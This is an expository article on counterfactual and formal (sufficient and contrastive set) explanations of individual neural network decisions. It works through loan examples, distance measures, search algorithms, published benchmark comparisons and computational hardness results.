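# Counterfactual explanations of individual neural network decisions and their compactness

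## What a counterfactual explanation of one decision says

A counterfactual explanation explains one output of a machine-learning model by naming a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation might be that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been higher. Researchers proposed the method in its present form in 2017 for automated decisions about people, and others have since applied it to images and text as well as tables of personal data. The main ideas come from older philosophical work on causes and on statements about what would have happened if things had gone differently.

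### One neuron, two applicants

For the purposes of explanation, a trained neural network is a function that takes a list of features, which are numbers describing one case, and returns an output such as a label or a score. The network multiplies and adds these numbers using its weights. The weights are fixed after training, so anyone who can run the network can find its output for any input, including inputs that no applicant ever submitted. The instance is the input whose output needs explaining. The decision boundary is the border in the space of all possible inputs where the output switches from one class to another.

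Suppose a lender decides on loans with a network of just one neuron. Its inputs are three yes-or-no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: a steady job, savings, and a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not). The features have weights 1, 1 and 2, and the neuron approves the loan when the weighted sum is at least 2. This is equivalent to the rule "(steady job and savings) or guarantor". *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same rule, without the loan setting, as its running example. Ann has only a steady job, so her input is (1,0,0), her sum is 1, and the neuron refuses the loan. Ben has all three, so his input is (1,1,1), his sum is 4, and the neuron approves the loan.

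*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) distinguishes explaining a model, which requires accounting for every input, from explaining an outcome, which requires accounting for only one prediction. Stating the loan neuron's rule explains that whole model in one line, but real networks have no such short rule. Even the small network in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which was trained to predict law students' grades from three features, has 941 weights. An explanation of one outcome can leave out nearly all of these weights, and it is what most people want when a decision has gone against them.

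### Why this output rather than that one

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophy and psychology for computer scientists, Miller (2017) writes this question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, the thing that did not happen. He imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Asked why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, the program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the user objects that an octopus also has eight legs, the leg count no longer answers the question, and the program should explain that it only sorts arthropods.

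So whether an explanation answers the question depends on the foil. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives an even plainer example. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a fine explanation if the alternative was not drinking, but a useless one if the alternative was drinking tea. People often leave the foil unstated, and the listener has to infer it from context. The loan neuron has only two outputs, so the foil is obvious. But when a network chooses among a thousand labels, an explanation that doesn't specify the foil may not address the alternative the reader has in mind.

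The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990, as *Explainable AI* (2017) reports, that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes of an event, since the answer only has to give the difference between two cases. The second case, the foil, may be imaginary or real, and *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) treats these as two separate kinds of question. "Why did the neuron refuse Ann rather than approve her?" compares Ann's application with one she did not make, and this is the kind of question that counterfactual explanations answer. "Why did it refuse Ann but approve Ben?" compares two actual applications, and the natural answer is that Ben has savings and a guarantor and Ann has neither. That answer is true, but as advice to Ann it lists more than she needs, since either savings or a guarantor would be enough.

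### The but-for test and the closest world

The but-for test is the oldest way to find the difference that matters. Under this test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Miller traces the idea to Hume, through David Lewis's reading of him. He also reports an eye-tracking experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues that suggests people reason this way. Participants watched two balls collide and judged what would have happened without the collision, and their eyes followed the path one ball would have taken.

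With a neural network, we can compute the outcome instead of imagining it. We change a feature, leave the others alone, and run the model again. For Ann and Ben, there are six such runs.

| Applicant | Single change | New input | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (1,0,0) | loses the steady job | (0,0,0) | 0 | refusal |
| Ann | gains savings | (1,1,0) | 2 | approval |
| Ann | gains a guarantor | (1,0,1) | 3 | approval |
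| Ben (1,1,1) | loses the steady job | (0,1,1) | 3 | approval |
| Ben | loses the savings | (1,0,1) | 3 | approval |
| Ben | loses the guarantor | (1,1,0) | 2 | approval |

Ann's lack of savings is a but-for cause of her refusal, and so is her lack of a guarantor. Ben's approval has no but-for cause, because if he lost any one feature, the other two would still get him the loan. Taken at face value, the test implies that nothing about Ben got him his loan, which is absurd. Philosophers have long known that the test fails in such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), there is now general agreement that the simple counterfactual analysis of causation needs refinement.

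The test also relies on a counterfactual sentence, whose meaning is less clear than it looks. Someone who says "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that there was oxygen and that the match was dry, and it is hard to specify in general which background facts a speaker holds fixed. Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 gave the answer that is still the most popular among philosophers, and the most criticised. They treat the ways things could have been as possible worlds, some more similar to the actual world than others. A counterfactual "if A, then C" is true when C holds in all the closest (most similar) worlds in which A holds. A world where the match is struck without oxygen is further from the actual world than one where it is struck in ordinary air, so it does not count.

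Adding a condition to a counterfactual can therefore reverse the decision. If Ann had savings, the neuron would approve her. If Ann had savings and no steady job, it would refuse her, because (0,1,0) sums to 1. Both statements are true, and they don't conflict because the second describes a more distant world.

Applied to a network, the account loses much of its mystery. The worlds are inputs, the background facts are the features one has not changed, and running the network settles what happens in each world. What remains open is how to measure closeness. Ignatiev and colleagues count the features on which two inputs differ. By that measure two approved inputs tie as the closest to Ann's, and the full closest-world explanation mentions both: had she had savings or a guarantor, the neuron would have approved her. Ben's closest refusals lie two changes away. He has to lose the guarantor together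 with either the job or the savings. (Without guarantor and savings, his application is Ann's.)

### How the idea reached automated decisions

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell start from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person S knows a proposition p only if S would not believe p if p were false. They replace the supposition that p is false with the supposition that another fact, q, is false. If S would not believe p in that case, they argue, q explains why S believes p. Replacing S with a model and the belief with the model's output gives an explanation of a decision that does not mention the model's inner workings.

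They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and all others had stayed the same. In their example, a lender denied a loan to someone earning £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000. Many such statements are true of any one decision. In their view, the ideal one changes the values as little as possible, so that it describes a closest possible world. A computer can search for it by trading off how far the model's score is from the desired score against how far the input has moved from the original.

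They had the European Union's data-protection law in mind and wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They argued that none of this requires opening the "black box". From the law-school network they produced sentences a student could read. For example, a black student with an entrance-exam score of 28.0 would read that their predicted grade would have been average if they had scored 33.5 and been of a different race.

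That sentence is evidence that the network's prediction for this student depends on race. For a white student, the search returned only a change in exam score, but Wachter and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that race played no part. A counterfactual gives only some of a decision's dependencies. In Ann's case, "With savings, you would have got the loan" is true, short and helpful, but it leaves out the guarantor, the feature with the largest weight in the neuron.

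This is perhaps why writers disagree about whether a counterfactual explains anything. Verma and colleagues hold that it does not explicitly answer the "why" part of a decision, but instead offers a way to reach the desired outcome. Wachter and colleagues consider the dependence to be the explanation. The second view seems better as long as the question has a foil. For example, Ann's missing savings do explain why she got a refusal rather than an approval, but they are only part of the reason, and she can't tell that from the sentence.

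### What to ask about Ben

Since no single feature decides Ben's case, it matters which question one asks. A contrastive set answers the question of what would have to change. It is a set of features that can alter the output when only they change, and none of its features can be left out. Ann has two such sets, savings alone and guarantor alone. Ben also has two, but each contains a pair of features, the guarantor with the job and the guarantor with the savings.

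A lender's auditor might prefer to know which facts were enough to determine the decision. These facts form a sufficient set, a minimal set of features whose current values fix the output whatever the others are. Ben's guarantor is one such set, and his job and savings together are another. Ann's only sufficient set is her lack of savings together with her lack of a guarantor, because her job makes no difference when she has neither.

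The third question is what caused the approval in this particular case. Theories of actual cause address it by loosening the but-for test. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses a version that allows several facts to be changed at once while some others are held at their actual values. If no facts are held fixed, the condition is the ordinary but-for test. Under any reasonable theory, Ben's approval should have some cause. Whether his guarantor counts as a cause alone or only as part of one depends on the exact definition.

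### Good counterfactuals, and three meanings of "minimal"

A good counterfactual explanation must first be valid, meaning that the changed input alters the model's output. This is easy to check by running the model on the changed input, which is an advantage over methods that fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour near the instance, since the formula may not match the model. The next requirement is proximity, which is how close the changed input is to the instance under a stated distance. For example, if an applicant would get a loan with either $10,000 or $50,000 more income, both counterfactuals are valid, but the first is closer.

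Sparsity is how few features change, and plausibility is whether the changed input resembles inputs that could occur. A counterfactual can be very close to the original input and still lack both. Researchers have found that adding a faint pattern to a photograph, barely visible to a person, can make an image classifier give it an entirely different label. The altered photograph is a valid and very close counterfactual, but it usually changes many pixels and seems to fall just outside the range of real photographs, so a person learns almost nothing from it. Wachter and colleagues concluded that it is at least as important for the altered input to come from a possible world as from a close one.

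Writers use the word "minimal" in three senses, which causes much confusion. It can mean that the total change is small, that few features change, or that no changed feature is superfluous. The first two agree for Ann, because a yes-or-no feature can only change by one step. They can differ for incomes and ages, since changing twenty figures slightly may move the input less than raising one income by half. The gap is large in practice. Ignatiev and colleagues ran an implementation of Wachter's method on tree-based classifiers for 21 tables of data, with between 7 and 60 features each. Its valid counterfactuals changed about 20.6 features on average, while sets with no superfluous feature averaged about two for the same predictions.

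"Minimal" can also mean few words, and an explanation that is minimal in the other two senses can still be wordy. The full closest-world statement about Ann names both savings and a guarantor, although each of the closest inputs changes only one of them. Also, one feature may take a single word to name ("age"), while another takes a phrase and a unit that most readers would have to look up.

### True of the model, true of the world

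A counterfactual about a model is a claim about what the model would return. Wachter and colleagues state that their counterfactuals describe only the beliefs of a subject S, which need not match reality. Their example is someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. The believer would indeed trust the person less if told of a birthday under another sign, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

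The same goes for their second experiment, on a network that scores women's risk of diabetes. For one woman, the explanation was that her score would have been 0.51 if her serum insulin level had been 154.3. One can check this by running the network. But the network learned from patterns in past records, so it can't be used to determine whether bringing her insulin to that level would change her chance of developing the disease. The explanation is still useful because, if the insulin figure in her file is wrong, she now knows that the error matters.

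A counterfactual explanation can mislead someone who treats it as advice. Recourse is a course of action by which a person could get a different decision, and acting to change one feature can change others too. Verma and colleagues point out that nobody gets a new degree without also getting older. Suppose the lender tells Ann that savings would have got her the loan, and she leaves her steady job for better-paid short contracts in order to save. A year later her input is (0,1,0), and the neuron's output is again a refusal. The lender's explanation was correct, but it assumed that her job stayed the same. Even if she had kept the job, the advice would have been good only while the lender kept using the same model.

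## Finding the smallest change that alters the output

Ann's application has three yes-or-no features, so only seven other applications are possible and anyone can check them by hand. Twenty such features allow more than a million applications, and incomes or ages allow endlessly many, so a computer has to search. Given a model f, an instance x and a distance d, the task is to find the input x′ that

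minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

When the model has more than two classes, the condition becomes f(x′) = y′, where y′ is the foil. The model and the instance are given, but someone must choose the distance measure.

### The distance decides the explanation

Suppose a second lender computes the score 3a + 4b − 10, where a is the applicant's years in her present job and b is her savings in thousands of pounds. The lender approves the loan when the score is 0 or more. Cara has one year in her job and £1,000 in savings, so her input is (1,1) and her score is −3. The lender refuses her loan because she is 3 points short.

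Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The shortest line from Cara to the decision boundary meets it at a right angle, so a and b rise in the ratio of their weights, 3 to 4. The smallest change is (0.36, 0.48), with a length of 0.6. Cara would read that she needs about four more months in her job and £480 more in savings.

L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes. One unit of b adds 4 points and one unit of a adds 3, so the smallest change is 0.75 in b alone, or £750 more in savings. However, this answer depends on the units. If the lender recorded savings in hundreds of pounds, the same £750 would count as 7.5, and the smallest change would instead be one more year in the job, which counts as 1.

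Wachter and colleagues remove this dependence by dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). To compute it, one finds the median of the feature in the dataset, notes how far each person lies from that median, and takes the median of those gaps. The distance is then

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k, summed over the features k.

If the MAD is 2 for a and 1 for b, another year in the job is a distance of 1/2 = 0.5, and another £750 in savings is a distance of 0.75/1 = 0.75. The smallest change is now to increase a by 1.

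| Distance | Smallest change for Cara | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.36 in a and 0.48 in b | 2 |
| L1 | 0.75 in b | 1 |
| L1 divided by MAD | 1 in a | 1 |

All three explanations are valid for the same applicant and the same model. The choice of distance therefore determines what the explanation mentions and how long it is. For a straight boundary like this one, the closest input in L1 distance needs only one changed feature. The closest in Euclidean distance changes every feature with nonzero weight, so with a hundred features its explanation could list a hundred changes.

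The law-school network shows the same effect. Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would make one white student's predicted grade, which was slightly above the mean, exactly average. The student had an undergraduate grade average of 3.1 and an entrance-exam score of 39.0. With unscaled squared Euclidean distance, these changed to 1.5 and 38.4. When each feature was scaled by its standard deviation, they changed to 3.0 and 34.0. With L1 distance scaled by the MAD, only the exam score changed, to 34.0. For another student, the unscaled distance led to a grade average of −1.6. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even absurd changes in them add little to an unscaled distance.

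Scaling by the MAD has two problems. If more than half of the people in the data share one value of a feature, its MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. The MAD also measures how much people differ from each other, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for one person to change. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, make this point about categories, noting that getting a new degree is hard however common degrees are. They count any change of category as 1 and let users set their own weights on features.

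### Gradient search, step by step

To find the closest input, Wachter and colleagues turn the condition on the output into a penalty. They minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the target score and λ is a penalty weight, which sets how much a missed target counts against distance. Training a network adjusts its weights while the inputs stay fixed. This search does the reverse:

1. Pick a target score, a small λ and a random starting point for x′.
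2. Compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the total rises or falls as each feature of x′ changes.
3. Move every feature a little in the direction that lowers the total, and repeat until x′ settles.
4. If the score is still too far from the target, raise λ and continue.
5. Start again from other random points and keep the best result.

For simplicity, the search for Cara's counterfactual starts here from her own application, with the scaled distance, a target of 0 and λ = 0.1. At first, raising a lowers the penalty at a rate of 1.8 and adds distance at a rate of 0.5, while raising b lowers the penalty at a rate of 2.4 and adds distance at a rate of 1. Both changes reduce the total, so the search raises both features. The penalty falls more slowly as the score approaches 0. Once the score is within 1.25 points of the target, raising b adds more distance than it removes in penalty,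 so the search begins to undo the change in b while a keeps rising. It settles at a = 1.72 and b = 1, so the L1 distance produces a sparse answer in which only a changes.

This input scores −0.83, so the lender would still refuse it. Raising λ to 1 gives a = 1.97 and a score of −0.08, and raising it to 10 gives a score of about −0.01. With this loss, the score approaches the target as λ grows but never reaches it, so one has to set the target slightly past the boundary or check the result and adjust the input until it crosses.

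The method needs the gradient of the model's output, so it works for neural networks but not for decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. It may not find the closest counterfactual, because a real network's loss has many local minima and the search can stop at any of them. Wachter and colleagues therefore restart it from random points. The L1 distance tends to produce sparse changes but doesn't guarantee them. Even with this distance, their search moved the race variable of some white students from 0 to 0.1, a value with no meaning. They solved this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the closer counterfactual.

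Mothilal and colleagues built on this loss in DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which finds several counterfactuals at once and adds a term that rewards differences between them. They also replaced the squared penalty. With a target probability of 1, a squared penalty keeps pushing the input after the decision has changed, so the change is larger than necessary. Their hinge penalty is max(0, 1 − z·logit), where the logit is the network's raw score before it is converted to a probability and z is 1 or −1 depending on the desired class. For an approval, the penalty drops to zero once the logit reaches 1, a probability of about 0.73. If Cara's score were a logit, the search would aim for a score of 1, raising it by 4 points when 3 would be enough. The extra point gives some protection against rounding and small errors.

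After its search, DiCE shortens the explanation by resetting slightly changed numerical features to their original values, one at a time, until another reset would reverse the new decision. On 500 test instances from each of four datasets about income, credit and bail, nearly 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, even when it was asked for ten at a time. Restarting a Wachter-style search ten times often gave duplicates or invalid inputs, especially on the bail data, which has only one numerical feature.

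### Searching with outputs alone

Growing Spheres, a method from 2018, needs only the model's decisions, which may be all a bank sees if it rents its model from another company. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) describes how the method samples random inputs in spherical layers around the instance, moving outwards until one gets a different output. It is simple, but it uses many queries, and a random point in a sphere almost always differs from the instance in every numerical feature.

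Guerrero and Rojas wanted to reduce the number of queries, since the model's owner may charge for each one. Their method, ACE, uses the inputs tried so far to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output at untried inputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. ACE then queries the input with the greatest expected improvement over the best one found so far, refits the Gaussian process, and repeats this with a growing penalty weight, much as in Wachter's search.

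In a two-feature test on artificial data, Growing Spheres used 501 queries to find a counterfactual at a straight-line distance of 0.592 from the original input. It changed one feature by 0.59 and the other by −0.05. ACE used 14 queries and changed only one feature, by 0.68. Growing Spheres found the smaller change, but most people would rather read the ACE explanation.

A third approach skips the sampling and looks up the closest record in the training data that the model puts in the other class. This record is valid, and it is also plausible because it describes a real case. But real people rarely differ in only one respect, so the explanation tends to list more changes than the person needs, as the comparison of Ann with Ben did.

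### Exact search in ReLU networks

With full access to the weights, we can do better than a good guess. In a ReLU network, the most common kind, each hidden neuron outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on and which are off, the network reduces to a weighted sum like Cara's score, and finding the closest counterfactual for that pattern is easy. Searching all the patterns is hard because there are so many. The small law-school network has 40 hidden neurons, which allows 2⁴⁰ patterns, about a trillion, although most of them may never occur for any input.

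Mixed-integer programming represents each neuron's state as a variable that must be 0 or 1, and links it to the neuron's sum with linear inequalities. A general-purpose solver then minimises the distance. It can discard many patterns of neuron states at once by showing that none contains a closer counterfactual than the best found so far. If the solver finishes, its answer is the closest counterfactual, up to rounding. If someone stops it early, it can still provide a lower limit on the distance.

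*PICE* (Villani, Albini and colleagues, 2024) takes a more geometric approach. Each possible pattern of on and off neurons corresponds to a flat-sided region of the input space. The algorithm lists these regions, cuts them along the decision boundary, and picks the nearest one with the desired output. To save time, it tests partial patterns first. If no input can produce the states off, on, on in the first three neurons, it skips all longer patterns that begin this way. A faster variant searches only regions near the instance and guarantees only a minimum probability of finding the closest counterfactual.

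Villani and colleagues say that earlier mixed-integer work on ReLU networks did not guarantee minimality. They are judging a competing method, and their claim is hard to reconcile with an exact encoding that a solver has run to completion. The basic version of their own method guarantees minimal Euclidean distance. For Cara, the closest input by that measure would change both features, so proving that it is the closest does not make the explanation short. They offer a separate variant for sparsity.

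### Learning the edits, or listing them

The methods so far solve a new problem for every instance, whereas *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to generate counterfactuals for any instance. This network edits the input in steps, selecting a feature and then a new value for it, until it selects the option to stop. It is trained to produce each counterfactual with a probability proportional to a reward, the product of its scores for validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity. Before weighting, the sparsity score is 1 for a single changed feature and falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each additional one. Users can forbid some edits after training, and the network then selects from the rest.

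*PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) uses a reasoning program instead of a second network. The program takes the permitted changes as logical rules and lists every allowed input that differs from the original in one feature. If none of these alters the output, it lists those that differ in two, and so on up to a limit.

| Method | Access to the model | What holds for the result |
|---|---|---|
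| Gradient search, including DiCE's original form | gradients | nothing without a check; closest only among nearby inputs |
| Growing Spheres | outputs | valid if the search ends; roughly the closest |
| ACE | outputs | roughly the closest, after few queries |
| Nearest training example | outputs for the stored records | valid, and a real case |
| Mixed-integer programming | all weights | the closest, if the solver finishes |
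| PICE | all weights | the closest in Euclidean distance |
| CounterFlowNet | class probabilities, for training | obeys the user's limits; validity needs a check |
| PACE | outputs | obeys the rules, with the fewest changes they allow |

Another advantage of PACE is that when it returns nothing, no permitted change up to the limit would alter the output. A failed gradient search or random search does not rule out such a change.

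### How short and how valid the results are

The recent papers use "sparsity" for different quantities, so one has to convert their figures before comparing them. Furman and colleagues first ran tests on four datasets, with each numerical feature divided into four bins, and reported the share of features left unchanged. Subtracting that share from one and multiplying by the number of features gives the average number changed. The table compares CounterFlowNet with a version of DiCE that searches at random, without gradients.

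| Dataset (number of features) | CounterFlowNet: features changed | CounterFlowNet: validity | Random-search DiCE: features changed | Random-search DiCE: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (20) | 6.2 | 99.5% | 2.4 | 100% |
| Adult Income (12) | 4.5 | 100% | 1.3 | 100% |
| Graduate Admission (7) | 3.1 | 99.5% | 2.4 | 100% |
| Student Performance (14) | 4.0 | 99.6% | 1.7 | 100% |

The older random search gave shorter explanations on every dataset, and all of them were valid. Furman and colleagues rank CounterFlowNet first because they combine sparsity with diversity, which is how much the counterfactuals for one person differ from each other. That is reasonable for someone who wants several options, but these results favour random search for a single short explanation.

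CounterFlowNet did better in a second test, on five datasets with numerical features left as they were. In this test, the DiCE baseline searched the training data for near examples. A numerical change counted only if it was larger than 5% of the feature's range. On a credit-card default dataset with 23 features, CounterFlowNet changed about 5.0 features and DiCE changed about 11.3. CounterFlowNet also changed fewer features on three of the other datasets, but it changed more on Adult Income, about 3.6 against 2.4. Its validity ranged from 94% to 100%, while DiCE's was 100% on every dataset.

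Iakovets and colleagues compared PACE and DiCE on 1,000 test instances from Adult Income, using a small neural network with only five features. PACE found a valid counterfactual for 24.0% of the instances and changed 1.24 features on average, while DiCE found one for 74.2% and changed 1.95. PACE's lower average may reflect easier instances, because each average covers only the instances where the method succeeded, and the ones PACE solved were probably close to the boundary. A smaller comparison in the same paper supports this reading. On 200 instances with the same rules for every method, a random search that drew only permitted inputs matched PACE, with 29.5% validity and 1.31 features changed. A cruder search that drew any input and discarded the forbidden ones succeeded less often, at 22.0%, and changed fewer features, at 1.09 on average. Iakovets and colleagues wrote simplified versions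 of the other baselines themselves, so those scores are weak evidence of how the original methods perform.

DiCE's results on Adult Income also differ between the two papers, with 1.3 changed features and full validity in one and 1.95 changed features and 74.2% validity in the other. The papers used different features, different networks and possibly different versions of DiCE. Such figures depend on the whole set-up, not just the method.

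Guerrero and Rojas tested ACE on random forests (collections of decision trees) for eight datasets. On 100 random instances from the diabetes data, ACE used 72 queries on average and Growing Spheres used 27,463. Two other methods that need only outputs used 1,239 and 1,753. ACE's changes were not always smaller, however. On the breast-cancer data, ACE had the largest average L1 distance (which the paper calls sparsity), at 7.6 compared with 4.25 for the best competitor. On the four datasets with only numerical features, ACE found a valid counterfactual in all 800 runs for chosen instances. Guerrero and Rojas write that no other method did, but their results table shows that Growing Spheres did too.

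### Why constraints lengthen the change

The basic search can recommend impossible changes. Mothilal and colleagues print DiCE's suggestions for a single woman of 22 with a high-school education, whose predicted income is below $50,000. One suggestion raises the prediction by changing her to a married man of 65 with a master's degree. An actionability constraint rules out such changes, for example by fixing a person's sex or allowing education to rise but not fall. A plausibility constraint rules out inputs unlike any that could occur.

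Both kinds of constraint remove inputs from the search, so the distance to the nearest remaining counterfactual can't shrink. It grows whenever a constraint removes all the closest counterfactuals. The number of changed features is less predictable.

With the scaled distance, Cara's smallest change was one more year in the job, at a distance of 0.5. If her contract ends in six months, a can't exceed 1.5, and the smallest change becomes half a year in the job plus £375 in savings, at a distance of 0.625. The explanation has grown from one feature to two. If she can't change a at all, the smallest change is £750 in savings, at a distance of 0.75. This stricter constraint increases the distance but brings the explanation back to one feature.

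Requiring plausibility can have the same effect. Suppose that among people in their first few years in a job, a and b never differ by more than 0.3. Then nobody in that group resembles the input (2, 1). The closest plausible approval is (1.6, 1.3), at a distance of 0.6, and it changes both features because their values stay close to each other in real people.

Furman and colleagues measured the effect of such limits on Adult Income. They fixed sex and race and let age only rise, then also fixed native country and let education only rise, and finally fixed marital status too. With all these limits, the average distance over the numerical features rose from 0.22 to 0.28, while the number of changed features stayed at about four. Validity fell slightly, from 99% to 97%. The limits in PACE are much tighter, permitting an average of only 57 inputs per person, and their main drawback is that many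 people get no explanation at all. When Iakovets and colleagues loosened the rules step by step until an average of 925 inputs were permitted, the share of instances with a valid counterfactual rose from 24.0% to 82.7%.

Programs have to approximate plausibility with something they can measure, and the available measures are weak. ACE and CounterFlowNet both use the local outlier factor, which compares the density of training records around an input with the density around its neighbours. ACE rejects inputs that score badly, while CounterFlowNet gives them a lower reward. Yet one of CounterFlowNet's published examples changes a man's family role to "wife" and leaves his sex as male. In another, a borrower's predicted risk goes from high to low when he is eleven years older, has one fewer credit line and has more late payments on his record. This second example is useful for debugging the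 model but doesn't help the borrower.

Written rules can catch errors like these if somebody thinks of them. All of PACE's explanations are plausible by its own rules, compared with only 4.2% of DiCE's, but Iakovets and colleagues acknowledge that PACE's perfect score is guaranteed by construction. In a check that did not use the rules, PACE's counterfactuals lay at an average distance of 0.354 from the training records, compared with 0.944 for those of an unconstrained search. The rules limit changes in education to one step at a time, which prevents a jump from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate. But they allow steps in both directions, so a person with a master's degree may be told what would have happened with only a bachelor's.

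## Smallest sets of features with a proof

Running the model once on a counterfactual input is enough to check its decision on that input. It doesn't show whether fewer changes would have been enough, or what the model would decide if another feature also differed. Claims about either cover many inputs, often infinitely many, so they need a proof. Researchers in formal explainability use automated reasoning to find sets of features for which they can prove such claims.

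### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Number the loan neuron's features so that 1 is the steady job, 2 is savings and 3 is the guarantor. Let f be the model and x the instance. A set of features S fixes the output if

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on all of S.

A set C can alter the output if

f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some input x′ that agrees with x on every feature outside C.

The set of all features meets both conditions unless the model's output never changes, so the definitions are useful only if they also require sets to be minimal, meaning that removing any feature would break the condition. Sufficient sets are the minimal sets that meet the first condition, and contrastive sets are the minimal sets that meet the second.

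| Applicant | Sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (1,0,0), refusal | {2,3} | {2} and {3} |
| Ben (1,1,1), approval | {3} and {1,2} | {1,3} and {2,3} |

A set that is minimal in this sense is called subset-minimal, and it may not have the fewest features possible. Ben's {1,2} is subset-minimal because neither his job nor his savings would be enough alone, but {3} has fewer features. The difference in size can be large. If a lender approves anyone who has either a guarantor or all of ten other qualifications, an applicant with all eleven has one subset-minimal sufficient set of one feature and another of ten. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that most methods for neural networks aim only for subset-minimal sets because those are much easier to find.

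### Each family determines the other

A hitting set of a family of sets contains at least one member of every set in the family. It is minimal if removing any member would leave it no longer a hitting set. Ann's contrastive sets are {2} and {3}, and their only minimal hitting set is {2,3}, her sufficient set. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of her sufficient set are {2} and {3}, her contrastive sets.

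For Ben, a set must contain the guarantor and either the job or the savings to hit both {3} and {1,2}, so his contrastive sets are {1,3} and {2,3}. The guarantor alone hits both of these, and so do the job and savings together, which gives {3} and {1,2} again.

For every model and instance, the sets of features that can alter the output are exactly the hitting sets of the sufficient sets, meaning those that share at least one feature with every sufficient set. The minimal ones therefore match too. Ignatiev and colleagues credit this result to work from 2020. A sufficient set fixes the output, so any change that alters the output must change at least one feature in it. Conversely, if a set H shares a feature with every sufficient set, the features outside H contain no sufficient set, so they don't fix the output and some change within H alters it. The same argument works with the two roles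 swapped.

By the duality, if any one of ten features could alter the output alone, every sufficient set must contain all ten. An instance with many one-feature counterfactuals therefore has only large sufficient sets, even though it looks easy to explain.

### Testing one feature at a time

The deletion algorithm finds a sufficient set as follows:

1. Fix every feature at its present value.
2. Pick a feature, free it, and check whether the output can now change for some values of the free features.
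3. If the output can't change, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

The length of the explanation can depend on the order in which we try to free the features. For Ben, suppose we use the order 1, 2, 3. We can free his job and then his savings, because his guarantor is enough for approval. Freeing the guarantor too would allow (0,0,0), so the guarantor stays fixed and the explanation is {3}. If we free the guarantor first, his job and savings together are still enough for approval, but we can then free neither of them, and the explanation is {1,2}.

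One pass is enough because freeing more features never makes the output harder to change, so a feature we could not free earlier cannot be freed later. When we test a feature, the ones we have already freed must stay free. We could free any one of Ben's features on its own, but freeing all three on that basis would repeat the but-for test's mistake.

A similar loop finds a contrastive set. It starts with every feature free to change, then goes through them one at a time, fixing each one if some change to the other free features can still alter the output. For Ann, taking the features in the order 1, 2, 3 leaves the guarantor as the contrastive set.

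The check in step 2 needs a solver, such as the mixed-integer programs that find closest counterfactuals, or a network verifier. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes how a typical verifier works. It computes bounds on the network's output over all the permitted inputs. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, it splits the problem in two according to whether one chosen neuron is on or off, and tries again on each half. It also searches for a counterexample, a permitted input with a different output. The number of subproblems can grow exponentially, so users set a time limit, and some checks end with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

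Several methods reduce the number of calls to the verifier. In their survey *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues describe a binary search that tests whole groups of features at once. It needs roughly k log m calls for m features, where k is the size of the largest sufficient set, so it helps most when the sets are small. Another method uses the duality. If changing one feature alone alters the output, the algorithm can put that feature in the sufficient set without a further test.

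### How hard the search is

The deletion algorithm makes only one verification query per feature, but each query can be slow. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) points out that such queries are NP-complete for neural networks. Every known algorithm for NP-complete problems can take exponentially longer as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that no fast one exists.

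Finding the smallest change that alters a decision is also hard. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) surveyed the known results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* and concluded that the problem is hard for ensembles and for most single models, with exceptions such as decision trees. They also proved that in some settings it is hard even to find a change within a fixed factor of the smallest one.

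Finding the sufficient set with the fewest features is harder still. We can check a proposed counterfactual with at most three changes by running the model on the changed input. To check that three proposed features fix the output, we have to rule out every input that shares those features but gets a different output, which is itself a hard problem. Problems with this structure belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* places finding the smallest sufficient set for general neural networks among the hardest of them.

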